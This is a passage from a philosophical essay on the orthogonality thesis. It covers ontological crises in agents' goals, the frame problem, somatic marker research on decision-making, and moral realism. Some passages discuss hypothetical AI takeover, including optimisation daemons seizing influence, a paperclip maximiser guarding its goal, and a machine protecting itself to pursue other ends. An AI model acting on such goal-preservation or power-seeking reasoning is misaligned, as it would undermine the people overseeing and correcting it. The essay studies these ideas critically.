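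This is a good model of opinions that are neither arbitrary nor forced, but a less convincing model of goals. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions and is too inefficient to be practical. The inductor's values change because Taylor has left the term "value" undefined and asked the inductor to form an opinion about it. If a designer instead defined value as the number of paperclips, the inductor would revise its estimates of how many paperclips each plan would produce, but the definition would stay the same.

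A commenter also argued that strong orthogonality already allows for undecidable statements. If the best way to make paperclips depends on an undecidable statement, that is part of what makes the problem hard, and anyone paid to make paperclips would face the same difficulty. Taylor replied that she was rejecting both strong orthogonality and diagonality, which does not answer this objection.

### Restating a goal in new terms

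Defining value as the number of paperclips works only while the agent's description of the world contains paperclips. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. The clip-maximiser's ontology includes stalls, clips and stamps. If it learned physics and began to describe the world as particles or fields, it would have to work out what its goal meant in those terms.

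de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an *ontological crisis*. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If its programmers give it a quantum description of the world that may not mention atoms at all, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. An agent like AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only what it perceives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since the builders care about the world and the agent might manipulate the signal.

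De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new ontology back into the old one. If φ(*t* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *t*, the new utility function is

U<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> φ(*t* | *s*) × U<sub>old</sub>(*t*)

To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the opposite direction. It adjusts both translations until each model can reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about what the agent's actions will do and what the agent will observe.

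De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at either end. It then discovers that there are five locations. The table shows the best translation the program found in ten runs. It also shows the resulting values for this goal and for a different one, standing in the old location 3.

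| New location | Corresponding old location | Value if the goal was old location 4 | Value if the goal was old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over intact, because the longer corridor still has a right-hand end. It is less clear how the other goal should carry over. Old location 3 was two steps from the left-hand end and one step from the right-hand end, and no location in the longer corridor is both. The translation favours new location 4, but someone who had always counted from the left would choose new location 3.

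Similar choices arise for paperclips. An agent that has learned physics can still recognise an ordinary steel clip, which weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10<sup>22</sup> iron atoms, so most familiar cases cause no trouble. But suppose the agent considers making clips of the same shape that are a hundredth as long. Each would weigh a millionth as much and would be too small to hold ordinary sheets of paper. If the translation gives each tiny clip even a 1 per cent chance of being what the old model called a paperclip, a gram of steel made into tiny clips counts as 10,000 expected paperclips, while an ordinary clip counts as only 1. The agent will then fill the world with tiny clips. If the translation gives them no chance at all, it will make ordinary ones. The original goal did not determine which size to make, because nobody had thought of clips that small.

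Taylor concludes that an agent's intelligence affects its goals through its ontology. She thinks that paperclips seem most natural as a goal at about human intelligence, and become a more awkward category as an agent's understanding deepens. Ideally, a new ontology would add detail to the old one without contradicting it, but historical changes in physics didn't work that way. Translating between ontologies therefore has to distort something, like matching a house plan to a building that has extra rooms and unexpected connections. An agent could choose the translation that distorts least, but Taylor doubts that rationality determines how to measure distortion, and the choice of measure seems more like another preference.

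De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large models. Taylor has studied the problem and is not convinced that it has a satisfactory solution. A commenter replied that this is very weak evidence that it cannot be solved.

Agents can handle some changes of ontology in an orderly way. In *Savage's theorem under changing awareness*, Dietrich (2016) considers agents that become aware of new possibilities or finer distinctions. Agents that satisfy six axioms revise certain utilities by rescaling and shifting them, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which leaves preferences between gambles over the same outcomes unchanged. They revise certain probabilities in a way that keeps their ratios the same. For example, an agent that learns that clips come in five colours can go on valuing them as before. An agent that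 finds out its basic categories were mistaken faces a harder problem.

### Reflection and the human brain

Taylor also argues that people's values change without any new observations, because reflection leads them to notice symmetries and dependencies between the things they care about and adjust their values to fit. One of her examples is that people are too cautious about small bets. Suppose Ana would always refuse an even chance of losing £100 or winning £110, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility and values each extra pound no more than the last, a pound must lose at least one-eleventh of its value to her for every £210 she gains. By the time she is £10,500 richer, a pound would be worth less to her than a penny is now, since (10/11)<sup>50</sup> is about 0.0085. Hardly anyone values money like that, so on reflection she may decide to take the bet.

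This is a weak example of a change in terminal values, because money is mostly instrumental. Taylor's better example is someone who believes they must keep the same atoms to survive, and is then persuaded that this belief treats identical arrangements of matter as different. They might stop caring which atoms they are made of. Taylor finds it hard to describe this as a new belief combined with an unchanged utility function. A follower of Hume could reply that the person always wanted to survive and had been wrong about what survival involves. It isn't obvious which description is right, and that supports Taylor's claim that the division between beliefs and values is unclear in people.

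She says that views of this kind are more common among people who have thought about the issues for longer. She gives no figures, and people who find such arguments attractive may spend more time on them. An agent can also notice a symmetry without caring about it. For example, a clip-maximiser could understand that staples are also bent wire that holds paper together without wanting to make them.

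Her remaining evidence comes from the brain, whose regions are connected in ways that scientists do not fully understand. Even a part that seems to store values may have absorbed facts from experience. Suppose Ana's feeling about waiting for the bus amounts to a score of 0.7. That could mean that she expects to be on time half the time and values a late dinner at 0.4, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It could equally mean that she expects to be on time 60 per cent of the time and values a late dinner at 0.25. If her brain stores only the score, it has no separate record of what she expects and what she values.

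Language also makes beliefs and values harder to separate, because people acquire some of their values through conversation and argument. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, has persuaded readers to change how they live. A person may also stop describing altruism as a means to their own happiness and start describing it as a terminal goal, while behaving much as before. Taylor acknowledges that none of this prevents a superintelligence from having values separate from its beliefs. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to give an AI human values, since people may not have a fixed set to copy.

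### What survives

One commenter argued that weak orthogonality still holds, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could have any coherent utility function stated in an ontology that closely matches reality. A designer who knew enough physics could therefore avoid most of the translation problem by stating the goal accurately at the start. Only goals that depend on a false picture of the world would be lost, and the thesis was never meant to cover goals that no agent could work towards.

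The commenter saw one possible exception, which Taylor calls *optimization daemons*. A system that searches through a huge number of programs may find one that pursues its own ends and takes over. Even a trader inside a logical inductor might manipulate prices to gain influence in the outside world. Taylor takes this as a sign that simple ways of separating beliefs from values fail when the system has enough computing power. The commenter was confident that an intelligent agent could design defences. Neither demonstrated their claim, but the failure of one design would not show that every design must fail in this way.

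An agent that foresees changes in its ontology also has a reason to prepare for them. Just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder, a paperclip maximiser would avoid carelessly translating its goal in a way that led to fewer of what it now calls paperclips. Taylor accepts that consistency is valuable to an agent. A logical inductor's probabilities must eventually settle, even for undecidable statements, because traders could otherwise profit from the swings. But an agent can want to preserve its goal without knowing which of several translations would preserve it.

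How much values change with intelligence is therefore still open. Taylor guesses that the two are about 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, though she says it is unclear what question she is answering. A commenter suggested 60 degrees. Another argued that aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those are acceptable to us. Taylor disagreed because she thinks people have less influence over the outcome than the commenter assumes, and that a superintelligence could hold human values only in a translated form.

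The need for translation does not clearly refute strong orthogonality, which compares an agent that wants paperclips with a worker whom an alien pays to make them. As the worker learned more physics, they would also have to decide whether the alien would pay for specks of wire. The worker could ask the alien, while the paperclip maximiser has nobody to ask, but it can settle the question however it likes and still plan just as well.

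## Does intelligence depend on evolved or human-like motivation?

Heylighen would deny that an agent that wants only paperclips could plan as well as a person paid to make them, because he thinks the person's thinking depends heavily on their other wants. He begins his argument with why living things want anything.

### From staying alive to noticing what matters

A thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water, while a river that runs dry does nothing to refill itself. Heylighen attributes this difference to *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts from food and other resources, and it dies if this process stops. Natural selection eliminated the organisms that were bad at it, so the survivors tend to act in ways that keep them alive and help them reproduce.

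Animals need internal tests that reject bad actions in time, because an animal killed by a poisonous berry cannot learn from it. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such tests *vicarious selectors* because they stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit a berry out. This test can fail, since some poisonous fruit is sweet, and evolution has gradually added others. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can recognise a thorn bush and imagine walking into it can avoid the pain as well. Heylighen traces these selectors back to the membrane of the simplest cell, which lets in useful molecules and keeps out harmful ones.

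A person has many of these selectors, and Heylighen argues that they never add up to a single score like a utility function's. Someone who is very hungry eats freely and remembers wanting to lose weight only when the hunger fades. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful. A walker may override a slight fear and keep going, but if a twig cracks nearby, the fear can take over at once.

The selectors also combine facts with values. A foul taste is both unpleasant and a prediction that the food will make the animal ill. A bat's echolocation distinguishes insects to catch from obstacles to avoid and empty space to fly through. Heylighen concludes that animals' knowledge and values evolved together, and that animals do not form a neutral picture of their surroundings before judging which parts matter. He therefore thinks Bostrom is mistaken to draw knowledge and values as two independent axes.

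### The frame problem

Heylighen argues that without such selectors, an agent would be as overwhelmed as a chess player who tried to check every possible game. He calls this the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the name in 1969 for a narrower problem with programs that reason from explicit rules. When Ana buys a train ticket, for example, the purchase doesn't change her friend's address or stop the station clock. A program needs some way to know this without a separate rule for every fact the purchase doesn't affect.

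Heylighen illustrates the broader problem with a language model's answer to a question. Suppose the answer is 500 words long and each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000. The number of possible answers is

10,000<sup>500</sup> = 10<sup>2000</sup>

No computer could score them all and choose the best. Even a trillionfold increase in speed would hardly help, since it would be like reducing the number to 10<sup>1988</sup>.

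He thinks a paperclip maximiser would be in the same position if it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. Its list would have to include rust, termites, blackouts, software bugs, nesting birds and meteorites, and the remedies would interfere with each other. Replacing wood with metal would prevent termite damage but introduce rust, and replacing the metal with concrete would introduce concrete rot.

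Planners usually avoid such explosions with *heuristics*, rules of thumb that direct the search to promising places. Heylighen objects that most heuristics suit only one kind of problem. The main exception is *hill-climbing*, repeatedly taking whichever next step looks best and backing up after a dead end. But hill-climbing requires an agent to estimate how promising each step is in its current situation, and Heylighen argues that this takes a system of values.

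### What language models take from their authors

Language models avoid the explosion by choosing only a little text at a time. Heylighen thinks they choose well because they have absorbed human values from the texts they learned to predict. For example, a model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". Developers then train the model further on people's reactions to its answers, which makes it even more likely to give answers that people approve of.

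He applies this to a model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. The model would collect what it knew about materials and machinery and might consider new molecular techniques. Even if one of those techniques could turn living tissue into paperclips, the model would never suggest using people, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. Each step has to be plausible by human standards as well as useful for making paperclips.

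A developer could try to force the model to care only about the number of paperclips. Heylighen thinks this would make it less intelligent, even at making paperclips. The model would ignore lines of thought with no obvious connection to its goal, look for loopholes in how its developer counted paperclips, and lose the values that had kept its search manageable.

### Does a planner need human values to narrow its search?

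The figure of 10<sup>2000</sup> is the number of answers an exhaustive search would have to check, and no practical planner searches that way. A language model that scores 10,000 candidates for each word needs only 500 × 10,000, or 5 million, scores to write 500 words. Heylighen would accept this, since it is close to his own account of how these models avoid an exhaustive search. The important question is whether the scores that narrow the search have to reflect human or evolved values.

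Game-playing programs suggest that intelligence does not depend on evolved or human-like motivation. AlphaZero taught itself which moves to consider without hunger, fear or human games to imitate. The network that Soemers and colleagues retrained for Misère Hex learned to narrow its search when pursuing the opposite of its original goal. These programs need to estimate which steps are promising, and one could call that estimate a value, but a planner can make such estimates without any concern for people.

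Games have fixed rules and a clear result, so they are much easier than running a factory. But a factory manager does not need a complete list of obstacles either. Suppose a factory makes 100 million paperclips a year, and there is an even chance that rust will stop production for a week, losing about 2 million clips. The expected loss is about 1 million clips. If a meteorite has a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping out the year's production, the expected loss is a tenth of a clip. A paperclip maximiser would therefore oil the machines and ignore meteorites. It can work out which danger matters from its goal and a few facts.

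This calculation works only for dangers that the agent has already thought of. Something has to make it consider rust before meteorites or the colour of the factory walls. The agent could use a language model to generate suggestions about what a good engineer might consider, and a separate component to pick whichever suggestion led to the most paperclips. The suggestions would depend on knowledge of what people find important, but the agent would not have to share those priorities.

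Such an agent might miss plans that no engineer would think of, so at first it could be better at ordinary human projects than at making paperclips. This fits Heylighen's view that intelligence built from human knowledge favours human goals. But the agent could improve its suggestions by learning from its own results, and he does not show that this would stop working when the goal was paperclips.

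Heylighen also thinks the texts that models learn from are highly unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft, but crime novels, court reports and histories of war are full of them. A model that can continue a thriller must have some grasp of what a murderer would consider relevant. Heylighen acknowledges elsewhere that the texts express a great variety of goals and values. If so, learning to predict them does not give a model one set of human values, and its answers may depend on which writers or characters the context calls for.

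His argument does show that a capable agent needs something to mark a few possibilities as worth considering before it weighs them. In animals, this selection seems to depend heavily on emotion and motivation. The best-known evidence comes from people with damage to one part of the brain.

### Patients who reason well and decide badly

A patient known as E.V.R. lost both sides of his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a region at the front of the brain above the eye sockets, because of a brain tumour. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he still had perfect scores on a standard test of flexible thinking and a normal short-term memory. When researchers described social problems to him, he solved them about as well as anyone else. In his own life, however, he repeatedly made decisions that harmed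 him and did not learn from the results. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) adds that he could not plan ahead and chose unsuitable friends and business partners.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio noticed that patients like E.V.R. also expressed and felt less emotion than one would expect. To explain the connection, *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) proposes that the brain learns to link kinds of situation with the bodily states that accompanied them. Suppose someone once lost money to a charming business partner and felt sick about it. When they later get a similar offer, the brain brings back some of that feeling, or a representation of it. This *somatic marker* makes the offer look bad, even if the person is not aware of the marker.

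Markers let people reject most options quickly and reason carefully about the few that remain. Damasio argues that without them, all the options look about equally good, and people have to work through them by logic alone, which is slow and prone to error. This is the closest human parallel to Heylighen's claim that values filter out what is irrelevant.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested such patients with a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players receive $2,000 in play money and choose cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The players do not know how the decks differ or that the game will end after 100 cards.

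| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | lose $250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | lose $250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | gain $250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | gain $250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, at first favoured A and B, and then moved towards C and D. E.V.R. and a few patients with similar damage kept returning to A and B. Nine patients with damage to other parts of the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general was not the cause. The healthy players who took the test again improved, but E.V.R. did no better on any of three later attempts.

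To test whether the patients were simply too fond of large wins or too little troubled by losses, Bechara and colleagues reversed the game, so that the better decks had heavier penalties but even larger rewards. The patients still chose badly. The researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad, and called this a "myopia" for the future.

Further evidence came from the players' skin, which conducts electricity better when they sweat. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1996) reports that healthy players began to sweat more just before they took a card from a bad deck. The patients sweated after wins and losses, but they did not sweat more before taking a card from a bad deck. In a 1997 experiment, half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

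Damage in infancy can have similar effects. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months (*Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, 1999). Their basic cognitive abilities were normal, but their social behaviour was severely impaired and they too were insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions.

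### Does the card game show what Damasio thought?

The 1997 experiment also seemed to show that healthy players choose well before they know why, which suggested that bodily signals guide their choices. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated it with 20 healthy students and more detailed questions. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most players could identify a deck that had given them good results so far, and they reported this more reliably than they acted on it. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain their good choices, although the experiment does not rule out unconscious signals.

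Maia and McClelland also question whether the patients are short-sighted. Each penalty arrives with the card that causes it, so a player who cares only about the next card should still avoid the bad decks. On average, the next card from A or B loses $25 and the next card from C or D gains $25.

They suggest the patients have trouble abandoning a choice that used to pay. Deck B has no penalty until the tenth card, by which time it has paid out $900. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients then played about as well as healthy people. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients learned to touch one pattern on a screen and not another, and then the experimenters reversed the rule without warning. The patients could say the rule had changed, but they kept following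 the old one.

The meaning of the sweating is also uncertain. In the original game, the bad decks have larger wins and losses as well as worse results overall. In an experiment described by Dunn and colleagues, the good decks had the larger wins and losses, and players sweated more before choosing a good deck. This suggests that they were reacting to the size of the stakes. In another study, 96 students played a modified version of the game. Only the best-scoring third sweated more before choosing a bad deck, but the middle third also learned to choose well.

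Damasio's group defended the hypothesis in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005). They pointed out that Maia and McClelland had tested only healthy people and had not measured skin responses. They also argued that the markers must involve emotion but can be conscious. Dunn and colleagues see this as a retreat that makes the hypothesis hard to distinguish from its rivals. They find reasonable evidence that the brain regions Damasio named are involved in such decisions, but much weaker evidence that bodily signals guide those decisions. The hypothesis is still in use, and *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025) presents it alongside a cognitive explanation.

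Even if these criticisms are right, the patients still had difficulties in everyday life, caused by an impairment that standard intelligence tests do not measure. Bostrom's sense of intelligence includes skill at planning, so in that sense the patients had lost some of their intelligence. Their cases therefore support the claim that good planning in humans depends on brain regions that also handle emotion.

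These cases of brain damage do not show that good planning depends on having particular goals. A chess program would play terribly without its evaluation function, but a different evaluation function could make it good at losing. Brain damage is like deleting the function, so a better test of orthogonality would be a person who planned well but whose emotions marked very different things as important. A stamp collector who is thrilled by a misprint nobody else would notice is a mild example, but the collector also has all the usual human motives.

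### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Sceptics about dangerous AI sometimes argue that intelligence requires evolved drives, and sometimes that machines can be intelligent without them and so will not want to take over. A sceptic cannot consistently make both arguments.

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) comes close to the first. The paper distinguishes problem-solving from *problem-seeking*, the bodily and emotional process by which people find goals, and criticises the orthogonality thesis because human intelligence combines the two. But it accepts that AI can solve problems without seeking them, so the criticism applies to people more than to machines. Its data, from 157 YouTube videos, concern public attitudes to AI and cannot show how minds have to work.

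Heylighen also accepts that machines can be intelligent without drives of their own. A language model does not maintain itself, and it stops if the power fails. He says it has *acquired preferences*, learned from people, but no inherent values. He therefore sees no reason for it to seek power or compete for resources. He would worry about AI systems that could copy themselves with variations, because selection would favour whichever copies spread best, as it does with living things.

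The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the second claim. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and says that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He thinks people who expect a clever machine to depose its masters are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto it. Humans often want to dominate because natural selection shaped them through competition, but an engineered machine need not share that desire. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares this fear to worrying that jet planes, having outflown eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

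The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun take the same view in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which Scientific American published in 2019. They write that intelligence does not create a drive for domination, any more than horns do, and that in AI it "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They note that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Such cases show that intelligence can exist without a desire to dominate, though a few species cannot establish a general rule.

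| Author | Can a machine be intelligent without evolved drives? | Could its intelligence serve almost any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Heylighen | Yes, if it learns human values | No |
| Pinker | Yes | Yes |
| Zador and LeCun | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes |

Pinker, Zador and LeCun agree with Bostrom on these two questions, although they are often cited against him. A machine whose goals come from outside its intelligence may have neither a desire to dominate people nor any concern for their safety. Their optimism therefore depends on further claims, such as Pinker's that engineers will test AI systems and add safeguards as they go along. The lack of a survival instinct is not enough to justify that optimism, because a machine without one might still protect itself in order to achieve some other goal.

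Pinker also argues that intelligence includes interpreting what a speaker means and finding the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. He thinks it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to rebuild matter and still destroy the world because it made an elementary mistake about what its instructions meant. This sounds like an objection to orthogonality, and it is a good reason to expect a capable machine to *understand* that its owner did not want people turned into paperclips. But understanding what the owner wants is a belief, and by Pinker's own argument having a belief is different from wanting something. Skill at balancing conflicting goals would also make no difference to a machine that had only one goal.

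### Human minds as a small cluster

Bostrom thinks people's intuitions about motivation rest on too narrow a sample. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains had the same basic structure and types of cell. Someone who saw the two brains side by side might not be able to tell which was whose. Bostrom argues that human beings form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, and that the differences between them look large only because people are used to comparing themselves with each other.

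He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably found such women attractive and did not ask why an insect would. Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to be ambitious may be making the same mistake, as Pinker says, and so may someone who expects it to grow bored with paperclips or feel sorry for the people in its way.

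The warning also applies to the evidence from brain damage. Even if every human needs emotion to decide well, a mind with a different structure might perform the function of emotion in another way. But people have very little experience with general intelligence that doesn't derive from human brains or human writing.

Every agent with limited computing power, human or not, has to ignore most of what it could think about, so Bostrom's warning does not answer Heylighen's main argument. AlphaZero is a better objection because it learned what to ignore without inheriting any human motives, though only in games it could play millions of times and always see the result.

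## Would a more intelligent agent discover what is right and act on it?

A paperclip maximiser might plan well without human emotions. But if turning people into paperclips really is wrong, a sufficiently intelligent one might discover that, as it would discover facts about chemistry, and stop. Its intelligence would then have changed its terminal goal, and the orthogonality thesis would be false for very intelligent agents.

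### Three premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. Philosophers call this view *moral realism*.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which things these are.
3. Any agent that knows what is right is moved to do it. This view is called *moral internalism*.
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent would be moved to do what is right.

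The conclusion depends on all three premises, and Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

| Premise | Who rejects it | What a very intelligent paperclip maximiser could do if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts exist | Anti-realists, such as Simon Blackburn and Sharon Street | Learn everything people believe about morality and find no further fact behind it |
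| Intelligence finds them | Moral sceptics, and realists who think moral insight takes more than intelligence | Make paperclips without ever learning that this is wrong |
| Knowing what is right moves an agent to do it | *Externalists*, including many who agree with Hume that beliefs alone never motivate | Know that it is wrong and do it anyway |

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

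Someone can reject moral realism and still think some moral views are better than others. Häggström is sceptical of realism but says he argues about ethics almost daily. He cites Blackburn, who is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stamp on babies.

The third premise looks doubtful if we imagine a moral truth unrelated to anything people care about. The essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* supposes that philosophers prove everyone has a duty to eat a prime number of bricks every other Tuesday. Someone could follow every step of the proof and still feel no inclination to eat a brick. Many internalists therefore hold a weaker view, that moral judgements move anyone who is psychologically normal or practically rational, but a paperclip maximiser might be neither.

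Dung argues that even the strongest internalism would not protect us. Strong internalists accept that a professor could give excellent advice on ethics but feel no urge to follow any of it. They only deny that the professor is making a genuine moral judgement when calling cruelty wrong, because a genuine one would come with a motive. If an AI declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that its judgement had not been sincere. That conclusion affects only how we describe the AI and gives it no reason to stop. Strong internalism also makes the second premise harder to defend. If an agent must care about what is right to count as knowing it, we need some further reason to think that intelligence alone would make it care.

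Even if all three premises are true, people might not be safe. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on what would follow if morality required maximising pleasure. A superintelligence would then have moral reasons to convert all matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure.

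### Why intelligence might improve an agent's goals

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog defends the argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, while giving the thesis about a 50 per cent chance of being true. On this view, skill at choosing means is one part of a general ability to reason. An AI that could take over the world would have to reason well about unfamiliar subjects of every kind, so it would be strange if morality were the one subject it got wrong. It would presumably know calculus and know that there can be no married bachelors, though it could not learn either from physical evidence. The lack of physical evidence for moral facts should therefore not stop it from discovering them too.

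Bentham's Bulldog also points to human history. We evolved to reproduce, but we learned to question some of our evolved instincts. We can imagine a brilliant machine that never questions its devotion to paperclips, but we can also imagine a brilliant scientist who rejects evolution, and we don't expect great intelligence to lead to that view.

The comparison with mathematics overlooks that a moral mistake need not hinder an agent's goals. If a paperclip maximiser makes a mistake in calculus, its factory may collapse, which gives it a reason to find the mistake, but if it is wrong about the value of human life, it makes just as many paperclips. People do study questions with no practical use, and an AI might too. However, mathematicians can often settle a disagreement with a proof, while a false moral theory need not contain a contradiction that a proof could expose.

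The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis in practice cannot regard knowledge and enlightenment as means of moral improvement, because knowledge would only make people better at getting what they already wanted. Aaronson believes that education has also improved what people want, and he credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 could care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it would usually take some effort to separate intelligence from good goals so completely. He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" in place of orthogonality.

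A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay replied that education makes people better because most already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. A reader who learns what life was like on a slave ship may become an abolitionist, but only if they already dislike suffering. The same facts would not change a psychopath, or a machine that cared only about paperclips, in this way.

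Aaronson also describes the Second World War as a vast test of orthogonality, which the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best scientists. But the Allies also had more people, factories and oil, so the result is weak evidence about intelligence and goals. His examples are better evidence about minds that start out like ours. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider several ways intelligence might make an AI kinder, such as giving it practical reasons to treat people well. They judge each to be insufficient, or unlikely unless designers deliberately prepare for it.

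### Pain on future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He isn't mistaken about any fact. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will feel it himself, and that Tuesday is just a name on the calendar. When the day comes, he will mind the pain as much as anyone would.

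Parfit used the example against the view that being rational just means acting consistently on one's preferences, whatever they are. On that view, the man could be perfectly rational, which Parfit found absurd. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if a fully rational man would start caring about his Tuesdays, a vastly intelligent machine would give up paperclips for something worth pursuing, such as pleasure.

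Bostrom says the man need not be unintelligent, because by "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction and planning. The man might compare every surgeon in the country and efficiently book his agonising operation for a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether the man is irrational. He makes a similar argument about morality. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack some faculty that full understanding requires.

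Even if Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" keeps the objection from arising, it answers anyone who claims that a machine with a foolish goal could not be dangerous. They would have to show that the goal makes the machine worse at planning, not just that the goal is irrational. Bostrom chose his definition to predict what powerful systems would do, whether or not their goals count as rational.

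The definition does not rule out that moral insight and skill at planning develop together. If reasoning is a single general ability, as Bentham's Bulldog believes, a machine with the skill Bostrom describes would have moral insight too. Dung discusses a version of this idea from the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that people's moral learning and their other learning depend on each other. If the same is true of AI, engineers might be unable to remove a system's responsiveness to moral considerations without damaging its ability to solve problems. Dung replies that this would make a superintelligence good at answering moral questions but would not make it care about the answers. The reply works if being responsive just means recognising what is morally relevant. If it also means acting accordingly, only evidence about how artificial minds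 learn could settle the matter.

Parfit's man is also a poor example of flawless planning. He would pay on Monday to book the Tuesday operation, then pay on Tuesday to cancel it. As Richard Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street compares the man at different times to people at war with each other. To avoid this problem, she imagines a man called Indy, who doesn't care about Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Once a week he becomes detached from pain, like a monk on hot coals. Street thinks Indy is not obviously irrational.

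Chappell objects that Indy may not really be suffering on Tuesdays, in which case he has no strange attitude to Tuesdays themselves. Suppose Indy must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday, after a machine has convinced him that it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as ever. This tests whether his preference is reasonable. A man who consistently chose the intense suffering could still be excellent at arranging it, which is all that Bostrom's reply requires.

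### The coherent monster

Street also discusses people whose values are bizarre or cruel but perfectly coherent. One is an imaginary Caligula who wants others to suffer, and would still want this after correcting every factual mistake and contradiction in his thinking. Another is Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else, as Schwartz and Velasco (2019) describe her. Street says Ann has a reason to buy a calculator, though she sees none, because a calculator would help her count. In Street's view, people's reasons depend on their own values, so Caligula may have no reason to be kind.

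This does not commit Street to approving of Caligula. According to a commenter on the blog exapologist (2013), she seems to separate a person's moral reasons from what they have reason to do overall. We could then call his actions immoral without claiming that he is making a mistake by his own standards.

Street uses these characters to challenge realists. If there were a moral truth independent of anyone's values, Caligula and Ann would be hopeless at recognising it, however carefully they reasoned. She argues that we probably would be too, since our own values would be just one ticket in a huge lottery. *Moral lottery* (2011) replies that lottery tickets all have the same chance of winning, but there is no reason to think that every possible moral system is equally likely to be true.

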